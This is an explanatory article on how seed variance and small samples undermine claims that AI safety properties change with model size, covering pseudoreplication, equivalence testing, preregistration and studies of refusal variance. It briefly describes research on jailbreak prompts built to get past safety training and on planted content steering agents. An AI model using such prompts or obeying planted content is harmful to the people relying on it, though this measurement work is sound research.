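# Seed variance and small samples in claims that a safety property changes with model size

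## What a scaling claim asserts and where chance enters

A scaling claim is a statement that some measured property of a language model changes with its size. Researchers usually measure size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In AI safety, the property might be how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists manipulation, or how widely it misbehaves after training on flawed data. The evidence is typically a plot of the property against size, with one dot for each of a few models.

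In a hypothetical example, a team trains three models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, gives each one the same 500 harmful requests, and counts the harmful answers. The 1-billion-parameter model gives harmful answers to 18% of the requests, the 8-billion model to 14%, and the 70-billion model to 9%. The plotted rates fall in a neat line, and the team writes that harmful answers become rarer as models get larger.

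Suppose the team retrains all three models from scratch with the same data, code and settings. The new models will not be identical to the old ones. Their rates might be 17%, 13% and 10%, which would make the claim look better supported, or 13%, 16% and 12%, which would leave no trend worth reporting. The team can't predict from the first plot which of these will happen.

### Models, runs and recipes

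A language model starts as a network whose parameters, or weights, have random values. In pretraining, the developer feeds it a very large body of text and adjusts the weights in small steps to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Fine-tuning is any later training on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Safety researchers also use it to study how a narrow, flawed set of examples affects a model's behaviour.

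The training recipe is the architecture, data, hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment) and procedure that the developer fixes before training. A run executes the recipe once and produces one trained model. A checkpoint is the model's weights saved at one point in a run, and a released model is usually a single checkpoint. So the dot at 18% represents one checkpoint from one fine-tuning run, which started from the model produced by one pretraining run.

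The recipe does not include the seed, which is the starting number from which software calculates its "random" numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence every time. The pretraining seed fixes the initial weights, the data order, or both. The fine-tuning seed fixes the random choices in the training after pretraining.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, separate the artifact, the particular model somebody tested, from the procedure that produced it. "The 70-billion model gave fewer harmful answers than the 1-billion model" is a statement about artifacts, and for anyone deciding which of these exact models to deploy, it may be all they need. "Harmful answers become rarer with size" is a statement about procedures. It covers models that nobody has trained yet, including the team's own three models on a second attempt. Put precisely, it compares averages: the rate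 that the 1-billion recipe would give over very many runs, against the same average for the 8-billion and 70-billion recipes. (Each size has its own recipe, so anything else the team changed along with size, such as the amount of text, goes into the comparison too.)

### What differs from one run to the next

The initial weights differ because a new seed draws new random values, and the data order differs too. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of text, so a different order leads to a different sequence of adjustments.

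What a seed controls depends on the project. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses pretraining runs whose seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, while its fine-tuning seed sets only the order of the examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the fine-tuning seed also sets the starting values of some added weights, because the paper uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. Readers therefore learn little from "we used three seeds" unless they know what the seeds controlled.

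Hardware adds variation that no seed controls. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits such sums among many units working in parallel and may add their partial results in whatever order they arrive. *DASH* (2026), a paper on reproducible training, traces one source of this variation to the attention calculation, where several units contribute to the same gradient (the quantity used to adjust the weights). Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation.

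A difference in the sixteenth digit can change the result of training, because each step builds on the weights from the last one and tiny differences grow. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports that changing one weight by a single bit is enough to produce a noticeably different model. A rerun with the same seed on ordinary hardware is therefore still a new run.

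### What differs when the checkpoint stays the same

Even with the weights frozen, running an evaluation again can return a different score. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software samples from them, so the same request may produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero makes the software take the most likely token each time. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that repeated queries can give different outputs even at temperature zero with fixed seeds.

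Chance also enters through the choice of prompts. The team's 500 requests are a sample of the thousands it might have written, and another 500 would have been a little easier or harder to refuse. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from sampled answers prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Sampling more answers per prompt averages away the prediction noise, but only adding prompts reduces the data noise.

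A judge, often another language model, then decides which answers count as harmful. Judges disagree about borderline answers, and changing the judge or the wording of its instructions can shift the whole score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that error from these choices does not shrink as the evaluator adds test items. Some of this error cancels in a comparison between sizes. If one judge is equally strict with all three models, its strictness shifts every dot by the same amount and does not change the slope. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), on agents that play in simulated mazes, makes the same point about test maps that all the agents share. But if the judge is more lenient with the largest model because its prose is more polished, that bias looks exactly like a size effect.

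### The additive model

A simple equation keeps these sources apart:

score = size effect + pretraining-run effect + fine-tuning-run effect + evaluation noise

The size effect is the recipe's average score at that size over infinitely many runs, and the scaling claim is only about this term. The pretraining-run effect is how far models built on a given pretraining run score above or below that average, on average. The fine-tuning-run effect is the further shift due to a given fine-tuning run. Both run effects include hardware nondeterminism as well as whatever the seeds control. Evaluation noise is the difference between the measured score and the rate the same checkpoint would show with unlimited prompts, answers and suitable judges. The two run effects and the noise each average zero over repetitions. The 18% in the plot might be the sum of a size effect of 14, a pretraining-run effect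 of 3, a fine-tuning-run effect of 2 and evaluation noise of −1.

The usual measure of how large the run effects tend to be is the standard deviation. If the team trained the 1-billion model twenty times, the standard deviation of the twenty rates would be roughly the typical distance of one rate from their mean. When values follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The variance is the standard deviation squared, and when independent effects combine, their variances add. Suppose that pretraining runs have a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points and fine-tuning runs have one of 2.4. The combined variance is 3.2² + 2.4² = 16, so the combined standard deviation is 4 points. These figures, like the plot, are invented.

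Parsons, Teare and Sitch (2018), in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, similarly split the error in a laboratory experiment into a part between subjects and a part within each subject, where a subject might be one animal or one blood sample. The equation simplifies the case of trained models. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warn that the variances they attribute to separate sources are not independent and do not simply add up to the total. The spread may also change with model size, and runs of one recipe sometimes form two separate groups, which a single standard deviation describes badly.

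### Why more prompts do not help

With one run per size, the team has three numbers, and each is a sum of terms that the team never observes separately. The table gives two possible explanations of the plot, assuming zero evaluation noise. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model size | Measured rate | If size explains everything | If size explains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 18 | 18, run effects 0 | 14, pretraining run +3, fine-tuning run +1 |
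| 8 billion | 14 | 14, run effects 0 | 14, pretraining run −2, fine-tuning run +2 |
| 70 billion | 9 | 9, run effects 0 | 14, pretraining run −4, fine-tuning run −1 |

Both accounts fit the data perfectly. The account in which size has no effect requires total run effects of +4, 0 and −5 points, which are ordinary if runs have a standard deviation of 4 points.

More prompts cannot decide between them. When each prompt adds independent noise, the variance of one dot around its size effect is

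pretraining-run variance + fine-tuning-run variance + (evaluation variance per prompt ÷ number of prompts)

and only the last part has the number of prompts in it. With half a million requests and a faultless judge, the team would know the first checkpoint's rate to a small fraction of a point. It would still have no idea whether a second 1-billion run would give 18% or 12%.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, imagine a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice, and who weighs the brain of one male and one female five times each. This gives ten data points but only one animal of each sex, and no later analysis can fix that. Scoring one model per size on 500 prompts has the same flaw. So does scoring many checkpoints from one training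 run, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore treats such checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. Several fine-tuning runs on one pretrained model show how much results vary due to fine-tuning, but they cannot separate the effect of the pretraining run from the effect of size.

One way around this is for the team to assume a shape for the trend, such as a straight line, and treat the scatter of the dots around it as noise. Fitting a two-parameter line to three dots leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating that scatter, and the conclusion then depends on the assumption that the trend is straight.

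### Reading the plot with statistical terms

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For an average over independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so four runs with a standard deviation of 4 points would give a standard error of 2 points. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains that the standard deviation measures the dispersion of the data, while the standard error measures the precision of the mean.

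A standard error measures uncertainty about a particular quantity, and papers can easily mislead readers about which one. With 500 prompts and one answer to each, the 18% has a standard error of about 1.7 points as an estimate of this checkpoint's rate. As an estimate of the average rate across runs of the 1-billion recipe, it has a standard error of about 4.4 points if the standard deviation between runs is 4 points. The team could not calculate that second figure from its own data, because the spread between runs cannot be estimated from one run per size.

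A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate. It runs from about 14.6% to 21.4% for the checkpoint and from about 9.5% to 26.5% for the recipe. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true value over many studies with sound assumptions, not the probability that a particular interval contains it.

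The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were true, including the hypothesis under test, which here is that size makes no difference. The smallest and largest models differ by 9 points. If evaluation noise were the only source of chance, and independent between the two scores, a gap at least that large in either direction would have a p-value of about 0.00003. If training runs also vary by 4 points, the p-value is about 0.14. Neither number is the probability that the trend is false. The smaller p-value indicates that at least one of its assumptions is wrong, but the wrong one may be that retraining doesn't change the score, and size may still have no effect.

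Statistical power is the probability, calculated before the study, that a test will detect an effect of a stated size. Suppose the true averages of the 1-billion and 70-billion recipes differ by 9 points. A team trains each model once, counts a p-value below 0.05 as a detection, and already knows the 4-point spread and allows for it. Its power is then about 32%, so it would miss the 9-point difference about two times in three. Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 50,000 raises the power only to about 36%.

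## Wording the claim before looking at the data

Suppose the team adds a fourth model, with 30 billion parameters, and it gives harmful answers to 16% of the requests. In order of size, the rates are now 18%, 14%, 16% and 9%. The largest model still does better than the smallest, but the rate rose between 8 and 30 billion parameters. Readers can accept or reject the claim that harmful answers become rarer with size according to whether they like it, because the team never specified what would count against it. The team should do so before any scores come in, because afterwards it is too easy to pick whichever wording fits the results.

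### Which models the claim covers

The team has to decide whether its claim is about its own checkpoints or about the training recipe. Sellam and colleagues drew the same distinction, between artifact and procedure. They took BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, and retrained it 25 times with different pretraining seeds. The original BERT beat all 25 reruns on a test of spotting duplicate questions but did worse than they did on a reading-comprehension test. Both results are true of the original checkpoint but are poor guides to what the recipe usually produces. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of the gap. Every rerun tests a claim about the recipe, but no rerun can refute a claim that is only about named checkpoints.

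Some claims, such as "Our 70-billion-parameter recipe refuses more reliably than this released model", compare an average over a recipe's training runs with one fixed checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues handle this design by treating the baseline as fixed and counting seed variance only for the recipe. The comparison is sound as long as nobody concludes from it that the recipe behind the released model is worse.

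The claim also needs to say which population of models it covers. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains in a similar way, such as Alibaba's Qwen3. For a claim about language models in general, the unit of analysis is the family, so six Qwen3 models that fall on a perfect line are still evidence from only one family. The claim should also state a range of sizes that somebody can check, such as "from 1 to 70 billion parameters", because "with scale" has no upper limit.

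### Four strengths of claim

Write μ(N) for the recipe's average score at size N. A team that tests the sizes N₁ < N₂ < … < Nₖ and reports that the score rises could mean any of these:

- Endpoint claim: the largest model scores higher than the smallest, so μ(Nₖ) > μ(N₁).
- Slope claim: a straight line fitted to the averages slopes upwards. Researchers usually put size on a logarithmic axis, which makes the slope a change per doubling or per tenfold increase.
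- Monotone claim: the score rises at every step, so μ(N₁) < μ(N₂) < … < μ(Nₖ).
- Extrapolation claim: the score rises at every tested step and goes on rising beyond Nₖ, up to some stated size.

The table applies them to five invented patterns. The scores are true averages with no noise, and the team makes its claim before training the 256-billion-parameter model.

| Pattern | Scores at 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion | Score at 256 billion | Endpoint | Slope | Monotone | Extrapolation to 256 billion |
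|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 14, 17, 21 | 25 | true | true | true | true |
| B | 10, 14, 17, 21 | 16 | true | true | true | false |
| C | 10, 18, 15, 21 | 19 | true | true | false | false |
| D | 10, 30, 4, 13 | 12 | true | false | false | false |
| E | 14, 6, 22, 13 | 11 | false | true | false | false |

Patterns A and B are identical up to 64 billion parameters, so no analysis of the first four sizes can show whether the extrapolation claim is true. Pattern C becomes monotone if the team leaves out either of the two middle sizes. Dropping sizes can make a non-monotone pattern monotone but never the reverse, which is a good reason to fix the list of sizes before looking at the data.

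A monotone rise guarantees both a higher endpoint and a positive slope, but patterns D and E show that either of these can occur without the other. With three sizes evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, they always occur together because the middle score does not affect the slope. The team's original sizes of 1, 8 and 70 billion are almost evenly spaced, so a slope fitted to their scores mostly compares the smallest and largest models. Each claim also needs its own statistical test, and a test of the slope cannot establish that every step goes in the same direction.

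### No trend, or no answer

Sometimes researchers want to claim that size makes no difference, for example that a safety method works as well on large models as on small ones. A p-value above 0.05 does not establish this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, treats "the effect is negligible" as a separate claim with its own requirements. The researcher decides in advance how large an effect must be to matter, then uses an equivalence test to show that the effect is smaller than that.

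The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out an effect above the upper margin and one to check whether they rule out an effect below the lower margin. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margins. Suppose the team decides that a change of less than 3 points between the smallest and largest model is too small to matter. An interval from −1.5 to 2.5 points then supports "no trend worth caring about" between those two sizes. An interval from −9 to 10 points would leave the result unresolved.

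With one run per size and a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the team's 90% interval for the difference would extend about 10 points on either side of the estimate. That is too wide to support a claim of no trend, whatever the scores were.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, since even a trivially small effect can look statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials and therefore uses equivalence testing. It sets no margin beforehand and reports the tightest one the data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses similar bounds but cautions that a margin taken from the data shows which effects the study can exclude, which is not the same as declaring equivalence. In one of its replications, the bound was so wide (±0.427) that the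 paper classes the result as inconclusive rather than null. The caution seems right for scaling claims. A bound is always worth reporting, but a claim of "no trend" needs a margin chosen before anyone sees the scores.

### The Hot Mess of AI

A prominent recent paper shows how much can hang on wording. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what the failures of very capable AI will look like. A system might consistently pursue a wrong goal, or it might fail erratically, doing something different each time. To measure this they split a model's error into two parts:

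error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when all of its error comes from variance.

Suppose a model answers a four-option question 30 times, choosing the correct answer, A, 18 times and B 12 times. Under the Brier score, one of the error measures in the paper, each answer is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the other three, and the error is the squared distance from the correct list. The average error is 0.8, of which bias² makes up 0.32 and variance 0.48, so error-incoherence is 0.6. Another model chooses B all 30 times, so its error is 2 and its error-incoherence is 0. The first model has less error but higher error-incoherence, because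 error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total error.

To compare model sizes, Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They collected 30 answers per question, three for each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Accuracy improved with size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and rose on the hardest, "though this last trend is noisy". When they repeated the test with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, error-incoherence on the hardest questions again trended upward with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

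In the classical version of this decomposition, researchers retrain a model many times, and variance measures how much the trained models differ. Hägele and colleagues state that they instead keep one model fixed and vary the examples in the prompt and the random sampling of answers. Their variance therefore describes a single checkpoint and does not include variance across training seeds. "Larger models are more incoherent" is a claim about training recipes, but the Qwen3 results only support a claim about the particular models tested.

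The paper also states its finding about size at several strengths. Larger models are more incoherent "in several settings" in the abstract, "sometimes" in a section heading, and "often" in a figure caption, while the conclusion is that smarter models "are not consistently more coherent". Different results would refute each of these claims. The last one holds if incoherence stays flat or rises with size in a single setting, whereas "often" depends on how many settings there are and how they are counted. A noisy rise on the hardest questions might support a claim about the endpoints or slope for one model family, but it is weak support for a claim that the trend is monotone.

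Critics argued that the abstract picked out the minority of results in which incoherence rose. They pointed out that incoherence stayed flat or fell with model size in most comparisons, including four of the five difficulty groups for Gemma 3, and said the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise. They also objected to the name "incoherence", because a model that almost never errs counts as highly incoherent if its rare errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. They saw no good way to draw conclusions about superintelligent systems from such a measure.

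The authors conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, and they apologised for a hastily written blog post. But they defended the results. By their count, two of three kinds of evidence showed a robust rise, and only the language-model comparison was mixed. The two were a small synthetic task and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. Both sides can defend their count, because nobody had decided beforehand which experiments would count or how much weight each would get. However, the survey records people's impressions, and the synthetic task used models of at most about 5 million parameters, so the mixed result bears most directly on a claim about large language models.

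The later texts are more careful, though not throughout. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" for what it used to call incoherence. In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues changed "evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents to "a piece of evidence", and they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which is a fair summary of the data. But the paper's abstract keeps the sentence about larger models being more incoherent in several settings.

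Later papers may omit the qualifications in even a carefully worded claim. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes the paper as claiming that coherence "degrades with model size", with no mention of settings or difficulty. More usefully, it reanalyses the same raw data and finds that most conventional measures of consistency moved in the opposite direction. Both results can be arithmetically correct, so someone who chooses the metric after seeing the data can choose the direction of the trend. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 0.6 to 0.2 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, its answers vary less, but error-incoherence rises from 40% to 50%.

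Wang (2026) reports a size comparison much more plainly in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*. Wang measured how often content planted in an AI agent's surroundings influenced its output. A line fitted to seven models tested under matched conditions had an R² of 0.25, and so explained a quarter of the variation between them, with a p-value of 0.256. Wang calls this a failure to resolve an effect of scale, "not evidence that none exists". This is the right reading, because the data are compatible with both a strong trend and a moderate reverse trend. An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and with seven models an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.9 in the observed direction to about 0.4 in the opposite one.

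### What to write down in advance

Preregistration means publicly recording the hypothesis, design and analysis plan before collecting data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers fill in a form on a website that adds a time stamp. They also state how much data they will collect, so that they cannot keep collecting until they get the result they want. Patra and Jha cite a comparison from psychology in which 96% of standard articles reported support for their first hypothesis, against 44% of articles that a journal had accepted based only on the plan. Researchers may choose to have the plan reviewed first when their hypotheses are riskier, so selective reporting may not explain the whole gap.

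Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a preregistration template for tests of language models, and most of it carries over to scaling claims. She tried 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis to test whether a number mentioned earlier pulls a model's estimates towards it. The results ranged from a strong effect to a strong reverse effect. She argues that preregistration still makes sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cheap reruns are what make an undisclosed search so easy. Scaling studies have the same problem even though new training runs are expensive, because trying another metric or another way of grouping the questions takes little effort.

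For the team with the harmful requests, a registration might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The recipe, in this one family, from 1 to 70 billion parameters |
| Metric | Share of 500 listed requests that draw a harmful answer, one answer each, scored by a named version of the judge with a fixed prompt |
| Sizes and runs | 1, 8, 30 and 70 billion, with a stated number of new runs at each; all of them reported |
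| Direction and strength | The rate falls with size; slope claim |
| Test | A named test of the slope, with its threshold; a change under 3 points across the range counts as too small to matter |
| Exclusions | Drop a run only if training breaks down by a stated criterion; count garbled answers as not harmful |

The team has already seen one set of scores, and Vaccaro's template also calls for that history. The existing plot belongs in the registration as a pilot, and the team has to test the claim on the new runs. If the team later departs from the plan, for example because it finds that the judge misreads one type of request, it can report the new analysis next to the planned one and explain the change.

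## How much pretraining runs differ when only the seed changes

The team's registration doesn't yet specify the number of new runs at each size. The right number depends on how much runs of one recipe usually differ, and measuring that requires pretraining the same model several times. Few groups do this because pretraining is the most expensive part of building a language model. Four studies from 2021 to 2026 give a fair idea of how much runs differ, though only the latest one tested models with safety training.

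### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Sellam and colleagues retrained a version of BERT that has about 110 million parameters and learns from English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Each of the 25 runs had its own initial weights and data order, and took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips. BERT fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation, so researchers fine-tune it separately for each task. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 25 models five times per task.

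On familiar kinds of question, the resulting models mostly gave the same answers. In MNLI, a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, two models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of the questions, compared with 90.1% for two models from different pretraining runs. On the other seven tasks in the same collection, changing the pretraining seed lowered agreement by less than 2 percentage points.

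The differences were larger on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. On the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, agreement was 88.3% within a pretraining run and 81.9% between runs. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Like HANS, many safety tests use inputs unlike anything in the training data, so HANS is probably a better guide to them than MNLI is.

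The project's main case study measured gender bias using Winogender, a set of 720 short sentences about people in 60 occupations, each with a pronoun that might or might not refer to the person with the job. Sellam and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of each BERT model to decide whom the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured how much the classifier's choices depended on the pronoun's gender, then correlated these 60 numbers with the real share of men and women in each job. A correlation of 0 means the choices do not follow employment statistics, and 1 means they follow them perfectly.

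Accuracy hardly changed between pretraining runs, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one of these models could have concluded that BERT's recipe was nearly unbiased or badly biased, depending on the seed, and would have seen no sign of this variation in the accuracy figures.

Some of this spread could come from the classifiers, since each pretraining run had five of them with different seeds. To check, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each of the 25 pretraining runs, and these averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. They then pooled the scores from all the runs and drew random groups of five, whose averages had a standard deviation of only 0.05. If pretraining made no difference, the two standard deviations would be about the same. The variance between runs was nearly five times as large as between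 random groups (0.11² against 0.05²), so most of the spread came from pretraining.

Sellam and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by continuing to pretrain each model on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). The treated models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the untreated range, so a comparison of one treated model with one unrelated untreated model could easily have shown a higher correlation in the treated one. The effect was clear because the study compared each treated model with its own untreated version, which largely cancelled out the peculiarities of that pretraining run.

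A study of model size cannot use this method, because a 1-billion and a 70-billion model never share a pretraining run. The closest parallel in the BERT project compared the treated models with 25 new ones trained on the swapped text from the beginning. The new models had a lower average correlation, 0.19 against 0.26, but the p-value was 0.13, so 25 pretraining runs on each side were not enough to establish a difference of that size.

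### Ten seeds at five sizes

The BERT models are all the same size. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) varied the seed at five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. It used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI that, unlike BERT, generate text one token at a time. It added nine runs to the existing one at each size, for 50 in total. Every run used the same documents, about 300 billion tokens, and the seed changed both the initial weights and how the software shuffled and packed the documents.

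Larger models had higher average accuracy than smaller ones, and with two exceptions the ten runs at each size had similar scores. This holds for the tasks that the models could do. On four of the eight multiple-choice tests, every size performed no better than chance, and models that are guessing will get similar scores whatever their seed.

The individual answers were much less stable. To compare them, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

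kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the chance level. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each chooses every option equally often. They would agree on 25% of the questions by chance. If they agree on 62.5%, kappa is (0.625 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.5. Both models could be 60% accurate and still answer 37.5% of the questions differently.

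Kappa between runs that differed only in their seed was about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5 for the rest of it. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect it started higher because the untrained models all began by choosing the same wrong answers. So two runs can have the same average score while getting different questions right. If refusal works the same way, two models with the same rate of harmful answers could be giving them to different requests.

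The two exceptions were both 410-million-parameter runs. Van der Wal and colleagues standardised each run's accuracy against the other runs of its size, and only these two of the 50 runs were more than two standard deviations from the mean. Both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the prediction error during training, and sudden drops in performance.

A study with one run per size would have had a one in five chance of picking one of these two at 410 million parameters. Its plot would then have shown a dip at the largest size, and readers could not have told from it that most other runs of the recipe lacked the dip. The exclusion rule in the team's registration should cover cases like this, for example by stating how large a loss spike must be before the team drops a run.

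Van der Wal and colleagues tried to spot bad runs early using simple statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread. The two unusual runs departed from the normal pattern long before their scores fell. But accurately predicting a run's final score took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so a team that waited for that prediction would save little compute by stopping a bad run.

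### Real differences or a bad test

Van der Wal and colleagues also ran three tests of how the models handle gender, and scores on these varied widely between seeds. They suggest the tests themselves caused this variation. Some bias benchmarks are short and contain poor questions, so models with the same underlying bias could get quite different scores.

The BERT results give some reason to doubt this as a general explanation. When Sellam and colleagues trained new classifiers on the same pretrained model, the bias scores stayed fairly close together. The scores varied much more across pretraining runs, which would not happen if the test returned mostly random scores.

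However, every classifier was tested on the same 60 occupations. One BERT model might give unusual results on a few of them without being more biased than the others across jobs in general. New classifiers built on that model would repeat those results, so consistent scores do not rule out a problem with the test.

Sellam and colleagues trained classifiers for five of the pretraining runs, 25 for each. Four runs moved closer together, but the fifth stayed apart, with an average correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.37 for the run they tested it against. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, accounts for both the limited number of occupations and the variation between classifiers, and it gave a p-value of 0.009 for the difference. But they chose that pair after seeing which run stood out. Five runs make ten possible pairs, and the simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by ten, raises it to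 0.09.

The pretraining seed probably changes how biased a BERT model is, at least sometimes. Van der Wal and colleagues could still be right about Pythia, because they used different models and different tests. All 50 Pythia models are public, so someone could check this fairly easily by splitting each bias test in half and scoring every model on both halves. If the models that look most biased on one half also look most biased on the other, the differences between runs are real, and better questions would not remove them.

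### Safety-trained models

None of the models discussed so far had learned to refuse anything. Chang and colleagues used 1-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models covered 25 recipes that differ only in their pretraining text, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. The researchers gave each model the same safety fine-tuning twice, once with each of two fine-tuning seeds, which produced 150 fine-tuned models.

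Chang and colleagues gave each model 3,212 prompts that contained a harmful request and were designed to get past safety training. They collected 20 answers to every prompt and had an automated judge mark the refusals, which gave each model a non-refusal rate for every prompt. They mainly wanted to know whether two models fail to refuse the same prompts, so they correlated these rates between pairs of models.

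Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, and this noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for it with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = measured correlation ÷ √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

A model's reliability is how consistent its rates are across repeated samples. To estimate it, the 20 answers were split into two sets of ten, the rates from the two sets were correlated, and the result was adjusted upwards because ten answers are noisier than twenty. In one group of twelve models, the reliabilities were around 0.945, and models from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930. Dividing 0.930 by 0.945 to correct for sampling noise gives about 0.984, so most of the apparent disagreement was sampling noise.

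The averages over all 25 recipes were:

| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe and same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Same recipe, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Different recipes | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

Changing the fine-tuning seed made almost no difference to which prompts a model failed to refuse. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation between models' failures by 0.173, and changing the pretraining text as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Even models from different recipes correlate fairly strongly, since some requests are easy for any of these models to refuse.

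Pretraining runs also differ in which prompts they fail on. Chang and colleagues picked out the prompts that a model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten. Another model from the same pretraining run also failed that often on 75.0% of them. The figure was 60.9% for a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe and 58.7% for a model from a different recipe. The pattern of failures on 50 randomly chosen prompts was enough to match a model to its pretraining run, out of 75, 98% of the time. A comparison of which requests a small and a large model fail on, with one run of each, is therefore likely to show differences even if size has no effect.

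### How often models fail to refuse

Most scaling claims are about the average rate over all prompts, and for that the results look different. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's average non-refusal rate, adjusted it for the judge's mistakes, and split the variance between the 150 models into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe (pretraining text) | 49% | 12% to 70% |
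| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

This is the additive model from earlier, with pretraining text in place of size. About half of the variance came from the recipe and half from the two run effects, but the intervals are too wide to show whether the recipe or the pretraining run matters more. The fine-tuning seed had almost no effect on which prompts a model failed on, but it clearly affects how often the model fails. A new fine-tuning seed seems to make a model stricter or more lenient on prompts in general.

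The percentages also depend on which recipes the study included. If the 25 collections of text had been more varied, the recipe's share would have been larger even with the same variation between runs. Likewise, a study that covers a wide range of sizes may find a large true effect of size, which would make the run effects a smaller share of the total. A spread in percentage points is therefore more useful to other researchers than a share of variance. A single model's average had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its recipe's average, close to the 4 points assumed for the hypothetical team.

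Chang and colleagues then estimated how often one model per recipe would give the wrong ranking. For each of the 300 possible pairs of recipes, they compared the ranking by non-refusal rate from a single model of each recipe with the ranking from the average of all six models of each recipe. The single models reversed the order in 23.4% of the comparisons, whereas random guessing would get 50% wrong. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because each single model was also part of the average used as the correct answer.

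If two model sizes differ by about as much as these recipes do, comparing one run at each size would put them in the wrong order about one time in four. A larger effect of size would make this error less likely.

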